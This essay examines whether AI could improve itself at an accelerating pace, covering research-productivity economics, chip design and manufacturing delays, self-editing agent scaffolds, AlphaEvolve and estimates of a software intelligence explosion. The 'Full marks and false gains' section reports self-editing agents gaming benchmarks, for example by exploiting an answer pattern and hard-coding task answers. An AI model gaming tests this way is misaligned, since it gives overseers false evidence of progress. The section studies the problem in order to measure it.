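The factor of 18 depends on which spending counts. It drops to 8 if each company's research counts only in proportion to the share of its patents that cover semiconductors, and rises to 26 under a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347, but that figure is a poor guide to the chip industry because Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's research. Any recent slowdown in Moore's law would make the true fall in productivity larger.

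The blog Nintil describes the calculation as measuring the cost of the same yearly progress, which can rise for reasons other than harder problems. Companies may have become wasteful or duplicated each other's work. Bloom and colleagues considered duplication and pointed out that research productivity would still show a clear decline if the growth rate of research effort were halved. Halving that rate would turn an 18-fold increase in effort into an increase of just over fourfold.

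Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object to the word "ideas". They find that firms now get more patents from each unit of research, while the growth that patents do not account for has declined. This matters less for self-improvement, which needs better chips rather than more patents, than for economists studying why growth has slowed. Bloom and colleagues had already defined an idea as something that raises output by a fixed percentage, and acknowledged that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

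Their figures also yield a rough growth exponent. Suppose that the percentage growth of chip density, A, is proportional to research effort, S, but falls as A rises because the remaining improvements are harder to find:

(dA/dt)/A = k·S·A^(−b)

Density, A, grows at a steady rate only if the rise in research effort, S, exactly offsets the fall in A^(−b). Effort grew by 6.8 per cent a year and density by 35 per cent, so b is 6.8/35, or about 0.19. If S had stayed constant, dA/dt would have been proportional to A^0.81, and each doubling would have taken 14 per cent longer than the one before. If effort had stayed at its 1971 level, density would have grown roughly a thousandfold by 2014 (about ten doublings) instead of three-millionfold (more than 21 doublings).

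An exponent of 0.8 is high, and it already includes most of the help that better computers gave to chip designers. But it is below 1, so the loop needed more and more people and money from outside to sustain even exponential growth. Chip sales presumably paid for much of this. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of link an economic feedback loop, in which higher output finances further research.

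### Researchers that run on their own chips

Spending more on research can add researchers, but it doesn't make each of them think faster. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, asked what would happen if the researchers were AI systems running on the chips they improved. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a simple version of his model. Suppose the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed becomes infinite after four years.

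The original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), is slower and depends on money. The cost of computing halves every four years when only humans work on it. Someone then spends a fixed sum each year on AI computer scientists, who make the cost fall faster, so the same sum buys more of them the next year. If the yearly sum initially buys as much research capacity as all human computer scientists combined, capacity becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, since such results usually mean that the equations have stopped working, but he thought it very likely that research capacity would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He also warned that computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies, such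 as the transistor and the integrated circuit, had arrived in time.

Neither version allows for improvements getting harder to find, but including this makes little difference. On the figures from Bloom and colleagues, each doubling of chip density takes 14 per cent more research than the last. If the AI researchers work twice as fast after each doubling, the next one takes 1.14/2, or 0.57, times as long, instead of half as long. The doublings then take 2 years, 1.14, 0.65 and so on, which add up to 4.7 years instead of 4. Letting research effort rise in step with A raises the growth exponent from 0.8 to 1.8.

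With the same chips and the same difficulty of finding ideas, growth is therefore slow if the research staff is human and fixed in size, but runs away if the staff is AI running on those chips. The runaway result relies on the generous assumptions that AI does all the research, that denser chips are correspondingly faster, and that research needs only researchers. Chip research also needs laboratories, materials and factories, which don't speed up just because the researchers do.

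### Why the length of each round matters

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord objects that Solomonoff's equations treat improvement as continuous, while real improvement comes in rounds, because someone has to finish the new chip before anyone can use it. If each round takes at least a year, at most ten rounds fit into ten years, and ten finite gains add up to a finite total, however large each one is. Reaching infinity by a certain date would take infinitely many rounds before that date, so the time per round would have to shrink towards zero.

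The length of each round also has to shrink fast enough. Ord proves that capability becomes infinite in finite time if and only if the total length of all the rounds is finite and the total gain from them has no upper limit. Two of his examples show that doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. In both, I assume that the first round lasts a year and capability starts at 1.

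- **An example that fails.** The rounds take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability goes from 1 to 2, 8 and 2,048, and the next value has 620 digits. But 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows past every limit, so only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and capability is always finite.
- **An example that succeeds.** The nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to capability. The lengths now add up to about 100 years, while the gains still add up without limit, so capability becomes infinite after about a century.

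The example that fails would be far more dramatic to live through, because it passes 2,000 in less than two years, while the one that succeeds takes almost ten years to get from 1 to 11. Ord's theorem is therefore a good reason to distrust predictions of a finite end date, but a poor guide to how fast progress is before then. Ord expects growth to accelerate for a time while the rounds get shorter. Once they reach some minimum length, growth would settle into a fast exponential if each round brings the same percentage gain, and it would level off later as capability nears a ceiling.

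### How long the steps take

Designing and making a new chip takes many months, even when the work goes quickly. Google designed, checked, built and installed its first AI chip in 15 months, which was quick, and a complex processor often takes two or three years. Once a chip is designed, the factory needs about 12 weeks to process a wafer, or up to 20 for advanced chips, and packaging and testing take about six more weeks, according to the Semiconductor Industry Association.

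John VerWey of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in 2021 that chip factories begun between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to production. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, even as computers became thousands of times faster. New ways of printing chips take even longer to develop. Researchers made the first images with extreme ultraviolet light in the mid-1980s, and factories began using it for mass production in 2019. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* places developing a successor to this technology among the feedback loops that take decades.

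These delays would interrupt Solomonoff's series early. After three doublings, computing would be eight times as fast as at the start, but the fourth doubling has to happen in three months, less time than a factory needs to make an advanced chip. If each doubling needed a new factory, the series would fall behind schedule at the second doubling. Like the emulated neuroscientists, the AI researchers could use the wait to plan, but they could not try out the steps in between.

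### AI in chip design

AI has so far mostly shortened the design stage. The best-known example is Google's AlphaChip, which Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2021. AlphaChip places a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, one at a time, then receives a score for the finished layout based on estimated wire length and crowding. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well, and practice on earlier chips helps it with new ones. Mirhoseini and her colleagues reported that in under six hours AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those that took human experts months.

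Google has used AlphaChip to help design several versions of its TPUs, the chips on which it trains its AI models, so the improvements do feed back into AI development. By Google's figures, AlphaChip placed 10 blocks in one fifth-generation TPU and made the wires 3.2 per cent shorter than human experts had. In the sixth generation, it placed 25 blocks and made the wires 6.2 per cent shorter. Shorter wires save some power and time, but shortening them this much in some of the blocks makes only a small difference to the whole chip.

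Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than older methods. In 2023 Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested a version based on Google's published code. It generally did worse than commercial software and than simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting bad ones. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that the San Diego group had used much less computing power, stopped training too soon and skipped pre-training on earlier chips. *Nature* reviewed the original AlphaChip paper and let it stand with an addendum.

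The reply is a serious objection to the San Diego test, since learning from earlier chips was the main point of the method. Google's use of AlphaChip also shows that it works well enough for real products. But this doesn't show that simulated annealing would have done worse with the same computing power, and outsiders can't make the comparison on Google's chips because the designs are secret.

The largest savings have been in labour. In 2022 Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said that adapting the company's library of standard circuits to a new manufacturing process used to take ten people most of a year, but that an AI program could do 92 per cent of the library in a few days on a couple of graphics chips. In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, the system that later rewrote compiler rules, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and that engineers had adopted the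 change for a future TPU. In 2026 *Design Conductor*, an AI agent from the start-up Verkor, turned a 219-word specification into a complete layout for a simple processor in 12 hours. The layout was for an academic model of a manufacturing process, so no factory could make it without changes.

Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to have AI design the chips it is trained on. The company raised $300 million in January 2026. If it succeeds, designing a chip may take days, and manufacturing will take up nearly all of each round.

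### Fast loops and slow loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three loops through which AI could increase its own computing power: writing better software, designing better chips, and building more chips with the help of robots. The odds below are Forethought's rough estimates of how likely progress in each loop would be to speed up once AI did all the work in it, leaving aside obstacles such as regulation and war.

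| Loop | Main delay | Odds of speeding up | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about 3 months | 50% | Trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and printing chips: many months | 65% | Millionfold |
| Chip production | Building factories: years | 80% | 100,000-fold on Earth |

The feedback loops most likely to speed up are also the slowest. Chip production has the best odds of speeding up because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that growth. For chip technology, Forethought starts from the historical record, in which each doubling of research inputs went with about five doublings of computing power per dollar. This matches the exponent derived from Bloom and colleagues, since 35/6.8 is also about five. Forethought expects a lower return if AI supplies the thinking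 but not the equipment, but still more than one doubling of computing power per dollar for each doubling of effort.

Improvements in chip technology may also run out. Forethought estimates that the current kind of chip can still improve about a hundredfold, which is less than seven doublings, or about 13 years at the pace of Moore's law. The full millionfold improvement would require chips close to a physical limit on how little energy a computation can use.

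The delays could shrink. Forethought points out that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days, so making more computing hardware need not take years. A fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, though, and nobody knows how to build a chip factory that grows like a fly. More practically, Forethought suggests that software would improve rapidly first, because it is entirely virtual and has the shortest delay, and that the resulting AI would find ways to build and refit factories faster.

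In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating just 5 per cent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Ord's objection applies to the prediction of infinite growth. Six years is also short for the chip industry, which at its average pace could build only about three factories one after another in that time. Most of the early acceleration would have to come from software running on chips that already exist or are on order.

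## AI agents that rewrite their own code

An AI agent that edits its own code can run the new version within minutes, because nothing has to be manufactured. Researchers have built such agents since 2023, and nearly all of them combine a language model with a scaffold, also known as a harness, which is the ordinary code that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. The model's abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developers set during training. In this design, the agent can rewrite the scaffold but can't change the weights.

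A better scaffold can help a lot. For example, a model that has to rewrite a whole file to change one line often damages long files. A tool that replaces single lines solves this problem without making the model more intelligent. These agents also start with far more knowledge than EURISKO had, so they usually have a good idea of what a piece of code is for before they change it.

### Archive, parent, edit, test

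*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023) describes one of the first of these systems. It is built around an improver, a program that takes another program and a way of scoring it, prompts a language model for better versions and returns the best one. STOP also runs the improver on its own code, scoring each new version by how much it improves other programs. According to *Dalek* (2026), average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models. The loop was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the language model, which STOP could not change.

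The best-known successor is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in a paper of the same name. It takes its name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for a real AI agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead:

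1. It keeps an archive of agents. At first this contains a single simple agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files.
2. It picks a parent from the archive. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
3. The parent reads the records of its own test attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code.
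4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, then 50 more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues let agents rewrite their own code for 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. The agents' best score on SWE-bench, a test of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added tools for viewing and replacing parts of a file, and had started making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best one.

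In one control run, each new agent replaced the last, so a bad edit made every later improvement harder. The full system avoided this by keeping an archive of earlier agents it could go back to. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

In the other control run, the original agent made all the edits. Scores rose at first, but the gains soon tapered off. This control is the more important one for compounding because its only change is to stop improved agents from editing later ones. Progress lasted longer when improved agents did the editing, which suggests that they were also better at editing agents.

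### Better at the task or better at improving

A rising test score doesn't show that self-improvement is compounding. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test called recursive gain. A system passes if it helps produce a successor that can make a similar further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from each system to the next. This definition is narrower than usual, but close to what Good's argument depends on.

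The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. The correlation was only 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks, so an agent's own score explained about 8 per cent of the variation in how well its descendants did. Some mediocre agents had better descendants than some high scorers did.

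Their system therefore chooses parents by the results of all their descendants so far. Its score rose from 40 to 56.7 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 53.3 per cent. The two-task difference could easily be luck, though the new system also used less than half the processor time. In a longer run on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent after 8,000 task attempts.

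In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) improved the editing step instead. Earlier systems showed the agent one failed attempt at a time. Their system also lets an agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or compare its attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the family tree. With the same number of edits and task attempts, its score on Polyglot rose from 50.8 to 93 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 78 per cent.

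In both systems, researchers devised the better way of improving. The agents couldn't change how the system chose parents or what evidence it showed them. The 15-point gap between the two Polyglot results is therefore a gain from human design, and it is large compared with the 27 points the older method achieved in total.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent follows code written by people to decide what to work on next. The agents in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) can rewrite that code too. Their gains in programming were about the same as the older system's, but the change helped in other fields.

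Zhang and colleagues also measured the ability to improve separately from the ability to do a task. They gave an improver, the part of the agent that edits code, 50 tries at building a program to grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and did not let it change itself during the test. The original improver usually gained nothing. Improvers that had evolved on two unrelated tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for training robots, gained 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and almost as much (0.62) without the rest of the code that had evolved alongside them. Agents from a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the same two tasks gained nothing.

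This is good evidence that the system got better at improving. The evolved improvers kept a record of past scores and notes on what had worked, which are useful in almost any field. But the 0.63 gain is misleading, because the starting program scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and part of the gain came from fixing that.

For the gains to compound, the better improvers would also have to pull further ahead as they kept improving themselves. Zhang and colleagues let evolved and original agents edit themselves for 200 rounds on the grading task. The evolved agents had a head start, but the original ones nearly caught up, reaching 0.61 compared with 0.64, a difference that was not statistically significant. Scores may get harder to raise near the top of the scale, which would hide some of the evolved agents' advantage. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results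 do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

### Is the frozen model the bottleneck?

If these gains do not compound, the obvious explanation is that the scaffold can only help a model do what it can already do. Zhang and colleagues name the frozen model as a limit on the Darwin Gödel Machine, and their transfer tests support this. They put different models into the starting scaffold and into the scaffold that had evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then measured the percentage of SWE-bench tasks each combination solved.

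| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23 | 33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 50 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19 | 59.5 |

The choice of model hardly mattered in the starting scaffold, and upgrading from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 brought no improvement, because the scaffold was the bottleneck. Once the agent had improved the scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly twice as many tasks as o3-mini. The bottleneck was now the model, which the agent could not edit.

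Still, a frozen model may be capable of much more than its first score suggests. Liu and colleagues raised the Polyglot score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8 to 93 per cent. This is higher than the published score of GPT-5, which by one estimate has more than a hundred times as many parameters, though the comparison is unfair to GPT-5 because it ran in a different scaffold. The evolved scaffold also helped other models. On SWE-bench tasks, a scaffold that had evolved with Qwen raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 45 to 75 per cent.

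*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, 2026) offers a way to reconcile these results. An agent built on a frozen model will eventually reach a ceiling, but new tools can widen the range of changes it can make, so its progress need not slow steadily before then. Bobadilla-Suarez proposes an experiment to test this but has not run it. In a related test, 30 agents from one family of models all failed at least one of the same tasks, and a majority of them failed 42 per cent of the tasks. Adding more agents built on the same model would not have helped much with those tasks.

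Games provide further evidence that both parts matter. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) let agents edit their scaffolds while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed scaffold, 59.3 when it could edit only its memory, and 77.5 when it could also write tools and instructions. But the memory-editing scaffold's designers report perfect scores on all 25 public games with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.0. Their agents may have had more than the 2,000 moves allowed in the 2026 paper. If they did not, switching to the newer model raised the score more than all the self-editing did.

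### Full marks and false gains

A second explanation is that the agents could keep improving, but the test has too little room left to show it. This clearly applies to some recent results. An agent that scores 93 per cent on Polyglot can gain at most 7 more points, however good it becomes at improving itself. The limit of the test doesn't explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine finished at 50 per cent on SWE-bench, because commercial systems were already scoring higher there. Its run stopped after 80 rounds because of time and cost, and Zhang and colleagues do not know whether it would have kept improving.

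The agents may also learn to exploit the test, much as one of EURISKO's rules gave itself credit for other rules' discoveries. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked for this in 25 combinations of model, test and scaffold-editing system, of which 21 showed statistically significant gains. For each combination, they made two comparisons:

- They disabled any shortcuts they could find in the evolved scaffold. The resulting fall in the score measures overfitting, or improvement that works only because of quirks in the test.
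- They gave the original scaffold as much computing power as the evolved one used, for example by letting it make more attempts. The resulting rise measures what extra computing power achieves without a better scaffold.

On average, overfitting accounted for 54 per cent of the gain and extra computing power for 14 per cent. That leaves at most 32 per cent for real improvement, and probably less, since some shortcuts are likely to have gone undetected.

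Some of the shortcuts were blatant. In a multiple-choice mathematics test, 21 of the 35 practice questions had an option saying that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option was always right, and all three scaffold-editing systems found the pattern. One small model with an evolved scaffold then correctly answered all 53 new questions with this option, but only 31 per cent of the others. In a test of simulated household chores, the scaffold grew from 66 to 503 lines, including a list of where 47 kinds of object are usually found. It completed every practice task without calling the language model.

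SWE-bench was harder to exploit. In four runs with one of the systems, shortcuts explained between 0 and 23 per cent of the gain. However, two of the four evolved scaffolds did worse than the original on new tasks, so even a gain without obvious shortcuts may not carry over. A run where Claude Opus 4.8 edited its own scaffold for SWE-bench produced no gain.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains transfer between benchmarks better than those of many later systems. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, which it had never seen, while the agent that evolved on Polyglot itself scored 30.7. An agent that had only learned the quirks of SWE-bench would not have come so close. Transfer from Polyglot to SWE-bench was weaker, raising the score from 20 to 24.5 per cent.

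Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested whether self-editing is a good use of computing power. On Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, they gave each method the same budget of five attempts per task. Single attempts with the original scaffold solved 67.6 per cent of tasks on average across three models. Making five independent attempts and using the test's own checks to pick a correct answer raised this to 82 per cent. When the five attempts were spread over successive versions of an evolving scaffold, at least one succeeded on 79 per cent of tasks, but the best version solved only 69.7 per cent on a single attempt. On new tasks, the evolved scaffold scored 63.2 per cent, the same as the original.

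The remaining failures on Terminal-Bench seem to come mostly from the model, since a simple scaffold is already enough for most tasks the model can solve. The games left plenty of room to improve, and special tools made a real difference there. This supports the frozen-model explanation, but only for scaffolds that are already good. When the scaffold is poor, self-editing produces large gains until the model becomes the bottleneck. Overfitting can then keep the score rising after real progress has stopped.

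Retraining the model would not remove the need for a reliable test. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems in *MetaRSI / RSI2* and found that 69 per cent aim at a target that a computer can check, such as a set of tests or an answer key. Some newer systems also try to improve the part that judges the work. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a code-writing agent and a code-reviewing agent together, but it still runs the full Polyglot test afterwards.

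### AlphaEvolve and the training of its own models

If the model is the bottleneck, a self-improvement loop has to produce better models to keep going. AlphaEvolve, the Google system that later rewrote compiler rules and simplified a chip circuit, was an early step toward this. It works on a population of programs, and the user usually supplies the evaluator that scores them, according to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). Unlike the agents above, AlphaEvolve normally edits a program for an outside task rather than its own code.

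In 2025 Google reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had sped up Gemini's own training. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which make up much of the work in training. This made that piece of code 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which freed up 0.7 per cent of the computing power in Google's data centres, and it sped up a widely used piece of code for running language models by about 32 per cent. Finding faster code took days of automated search, where engineers had needed months.

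AlphaEvolve does benefit from its own improvement, but only slightly and slowly. The 1 per cent saving is about a day in a three-month training run. Google estimated that a full cycle takes months, because AlphaEvolve benefits only when the next model is ready. If each cycle took three months and cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving the training time would take about 70 cycles, or 17 years. This calculation illustrates how little one discovery adds. It is not a forecast, because a real cycle would include many such discoveries at once.

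AlphaEvolve also required a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used it for mathematics, reports that they spent many months working out which goals and constraints would guide it to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve may have done so well at making code faster because speed is easy to score precisely.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much simpler system called autoresearch. An AI agent edits the code that trains a small language model, runs the training for exactly five minutes and checks how well the resulting model predicts new text. It keeps changes that help and tries again. According to the blog Garry's List, it runs about 100 experiments a night.

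Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left the agent running for two days, in which it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 changes that made training faster, a success rate of about 3 per cent. Together, the 20 changes cut the training time of a larger model by about 11 per cent. It is a good sign that they worked on a model the agent had not experimented on, though that model was still small by commercial standards.

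Others soon adapted the method to different problems. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used a version of it on Liquid, a program for building web pages that he first wrote in 2005. Willison reports that it found dozens of small improvements that together made Liquid 53 per cent faster and cut its memory requests by 61 per cent. This is far more than AlphaEvolve gained on LLVM's compiler, even though people had worked on both programs for about two decades. Compiler developers have always concentrated on speed, so they had probably left fewer easy gains.

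None of these runs produced a better agent. A faster Liquid does not help the agent that improved it, and Karpathy's agent used a commercial model that was far more capable than the small one it was training. Faster training made the experiments slightly more informative, because each five-minute run got further. But an 11 per cent gain would lead to a better agent only if the company behind the agent's model found similar gains in its own training code. AI companies, including Anthropic, now use their models for this kind of work.

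## Automated AI research on a fixed stock of chips

An agent that can only edit its scaffold is limited by its model, and building a better model takes a great deal of research. If AI systems did all of that research, from choosing questions to running experiments, while the stock of chips stayed the same, all further progress would have to come from software, and no step would have to wait for new chips to be manufactured. Software here means everything about an AI system except its hardware: algorithms, training data, training methods and scaffolds.

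### When the researchers are software

Economists use a simple model for this case. Let A be the level of software and L the amount of research labour:

dA/dt = L^λ A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress, but the true value is probably lower because researchers working in parallel duplicate some work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

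If the researchers are humans and their number is fixed, L is constant and the growth exponent is 1 − β. That is below 1 whenever improvements get harder to find, so progress slows down. If the researchers are AI systems, software that is twice as good lets the same chips do twice as much research. L is then proportional to A and, leaving out a constant, the equation becomes:

dA/dt = A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

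The growth exponent is now 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 if λ is greater than β. The ratio λ/β is called the return to research, r, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table uses λ = 0.8 and assumes the first doubling takes six months.

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research (r) | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent | 1.3 | 0.8 |
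| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.81 | 1.15 |
| First five doublings, in months | 6, 4.9, 4.0, 3.2, 2.6 | 6, 6.9, 7.9, 9.1, 10.4 |
| First ten doublings together | 28 months | 121 months |

In the left-hand column, infinitely many doublings fit into 32 months. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, this could only happen if the generation time rapidly approached zero. Progress in the right-hand column fizzles, but it still amounts to a thousandfold improvement in ten years with no new chips.

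Researchers can estimate r before AI does all the research. In the first equation, A grows at the rate L^λ A^(−β). This rate is steady only if λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, so r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort, or the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. The same ratio is about five for chips, but chip progress did not run away, because better chips did not add more chip designers.

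### Estimates of the return to research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gathers estimates of r from several fields. Most come from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error (how much data it takes) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
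| Solving logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant of Epoch's estimates, though its range is wide, from 0.8 to 2.4. It also measures research effort by the number of researchers in the field, which ignores changes in how good they are. The estimate for algorithms in general is much rougher. It is the typical improvement in algorithms, 28 per cent a year, divided by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 per cent a year.

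These figures mostly measure efficiency and leave out both new abilities and improvements that developers make after the main training run, so Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the stock of chips grew over the period the data cover. That growth let researchers run more experiments each year, and each new scale of hardware gave them new easy improvements to find. Eth and Davidson conclude that accelerating progress on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely", but that nobody can be confident either way.

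Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make the adjustments one at a time:

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
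| Researchers get no new scale of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Easy gains run out before AI does all the research | 1.2 |

Only the starting point is a direct estimate of r. The five adjustments rest on evidence of varying quality and a good deal of judgement, and they almost cancel out. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, and put the chance that progress would accelerate, at least at first, at about 60 per cent. That probability follows from the range, because they spread probability evenly over it on a logarithmic scale, and 58 per cent of that scale lies above 1. A range of 0.3 to 2.7 would give 45 per cent.

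Even if r is above 1, the acceleration may be slight. In their central case λ is 0.6, but AI labour counts for half of the research input, and the other half is computing power for experiments, which is fixed. That halves the effect of extra AI labour to 0.3. With β at 0.25, the growth exponent is 1.05, and each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last.

### How large the burst would be, and how it would end

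The initial speed-up from full automation matters as much as the acceleration that follows. Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies that by 5.5, which makes progress about 15 times as fast overall. Estimates based on surveys of AI researchers range from 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden settle on a lower figure of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

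If software now doubles every three months, an eightfold speed-up would cut the doubling time to 11 days. A doubling here means a gain in capability as useful as having twice as many AI workers. With a growth exponent of 1.05, the runaway date would be 11 months away if the first doubling took 11 days, compared with 29 years if it took 12 months.

The burst would end as software approached the limit of what any program could do with the chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to that limit by starting with the human brain. A person's learning up to adulthood takes roughly 10^24 calculations, while training the first AI that can do all AI research might take 10^28. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement, give or take a factor of 100, before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They add another four to ten factors of ten because the brain is probably not the best possible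 learner. For example, people see little data for the size of their brains and spend only part of their time on anything relevant to their work. The total is 6 to 16 factors of ten, or 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, since the effective computing power behind AI has been growing about tenfold a year.

In the simulations, r falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero when software hits its limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit, and progress slows from then on. The table gives the chance that software improvements alone would compress several years of overall AI progress into a short time.

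| Progress at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

For scale, about three years separate GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT, and another three separate ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

Most of the 60 per cent chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year doesn't depend on compounding. If software progress became eight times as fast and then held steady, a year would bring eight years of software progress. Davidson and Houlden credit software with half of all AI progress, so this counts as four years of overall progress. The 20 per cent chance of ten years in one depends more on r staying above 1 for a long time, which requires the limit to be far away, and they trust their estimate of that distance least.

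New models also take months to train, which could slow the loop. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for instance, they could cut each run to a third of its length and still train the model with ten times as much effective computing power. When Davidson and Houlden include this trade-off in the simulation, the probabilities hardly change.

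### The 15 per cent threshold

Forecasts of full automation depend on conditions that nobody has observed. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether today's loop, in which AI helps human researchers, is strong enough to sustain itself. They multiply three elasticities:

1. **Research effort to software.** This is the return to research, r. They take it to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.
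2. **Software to capability.** They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Judging by how scores rise with training compute, one more point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency.
3. **Capability back to research effort.** This is how much more research gets done when the AI is one point better, and there is almost no direct evidence on it.

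Since r is about 1, the extra 15 per cent of efficiency requires about 15 per cent more research effort. Progress therefore sustains itself only if each point of capability raises research productivity by at least 15 per cent. One point is the small difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

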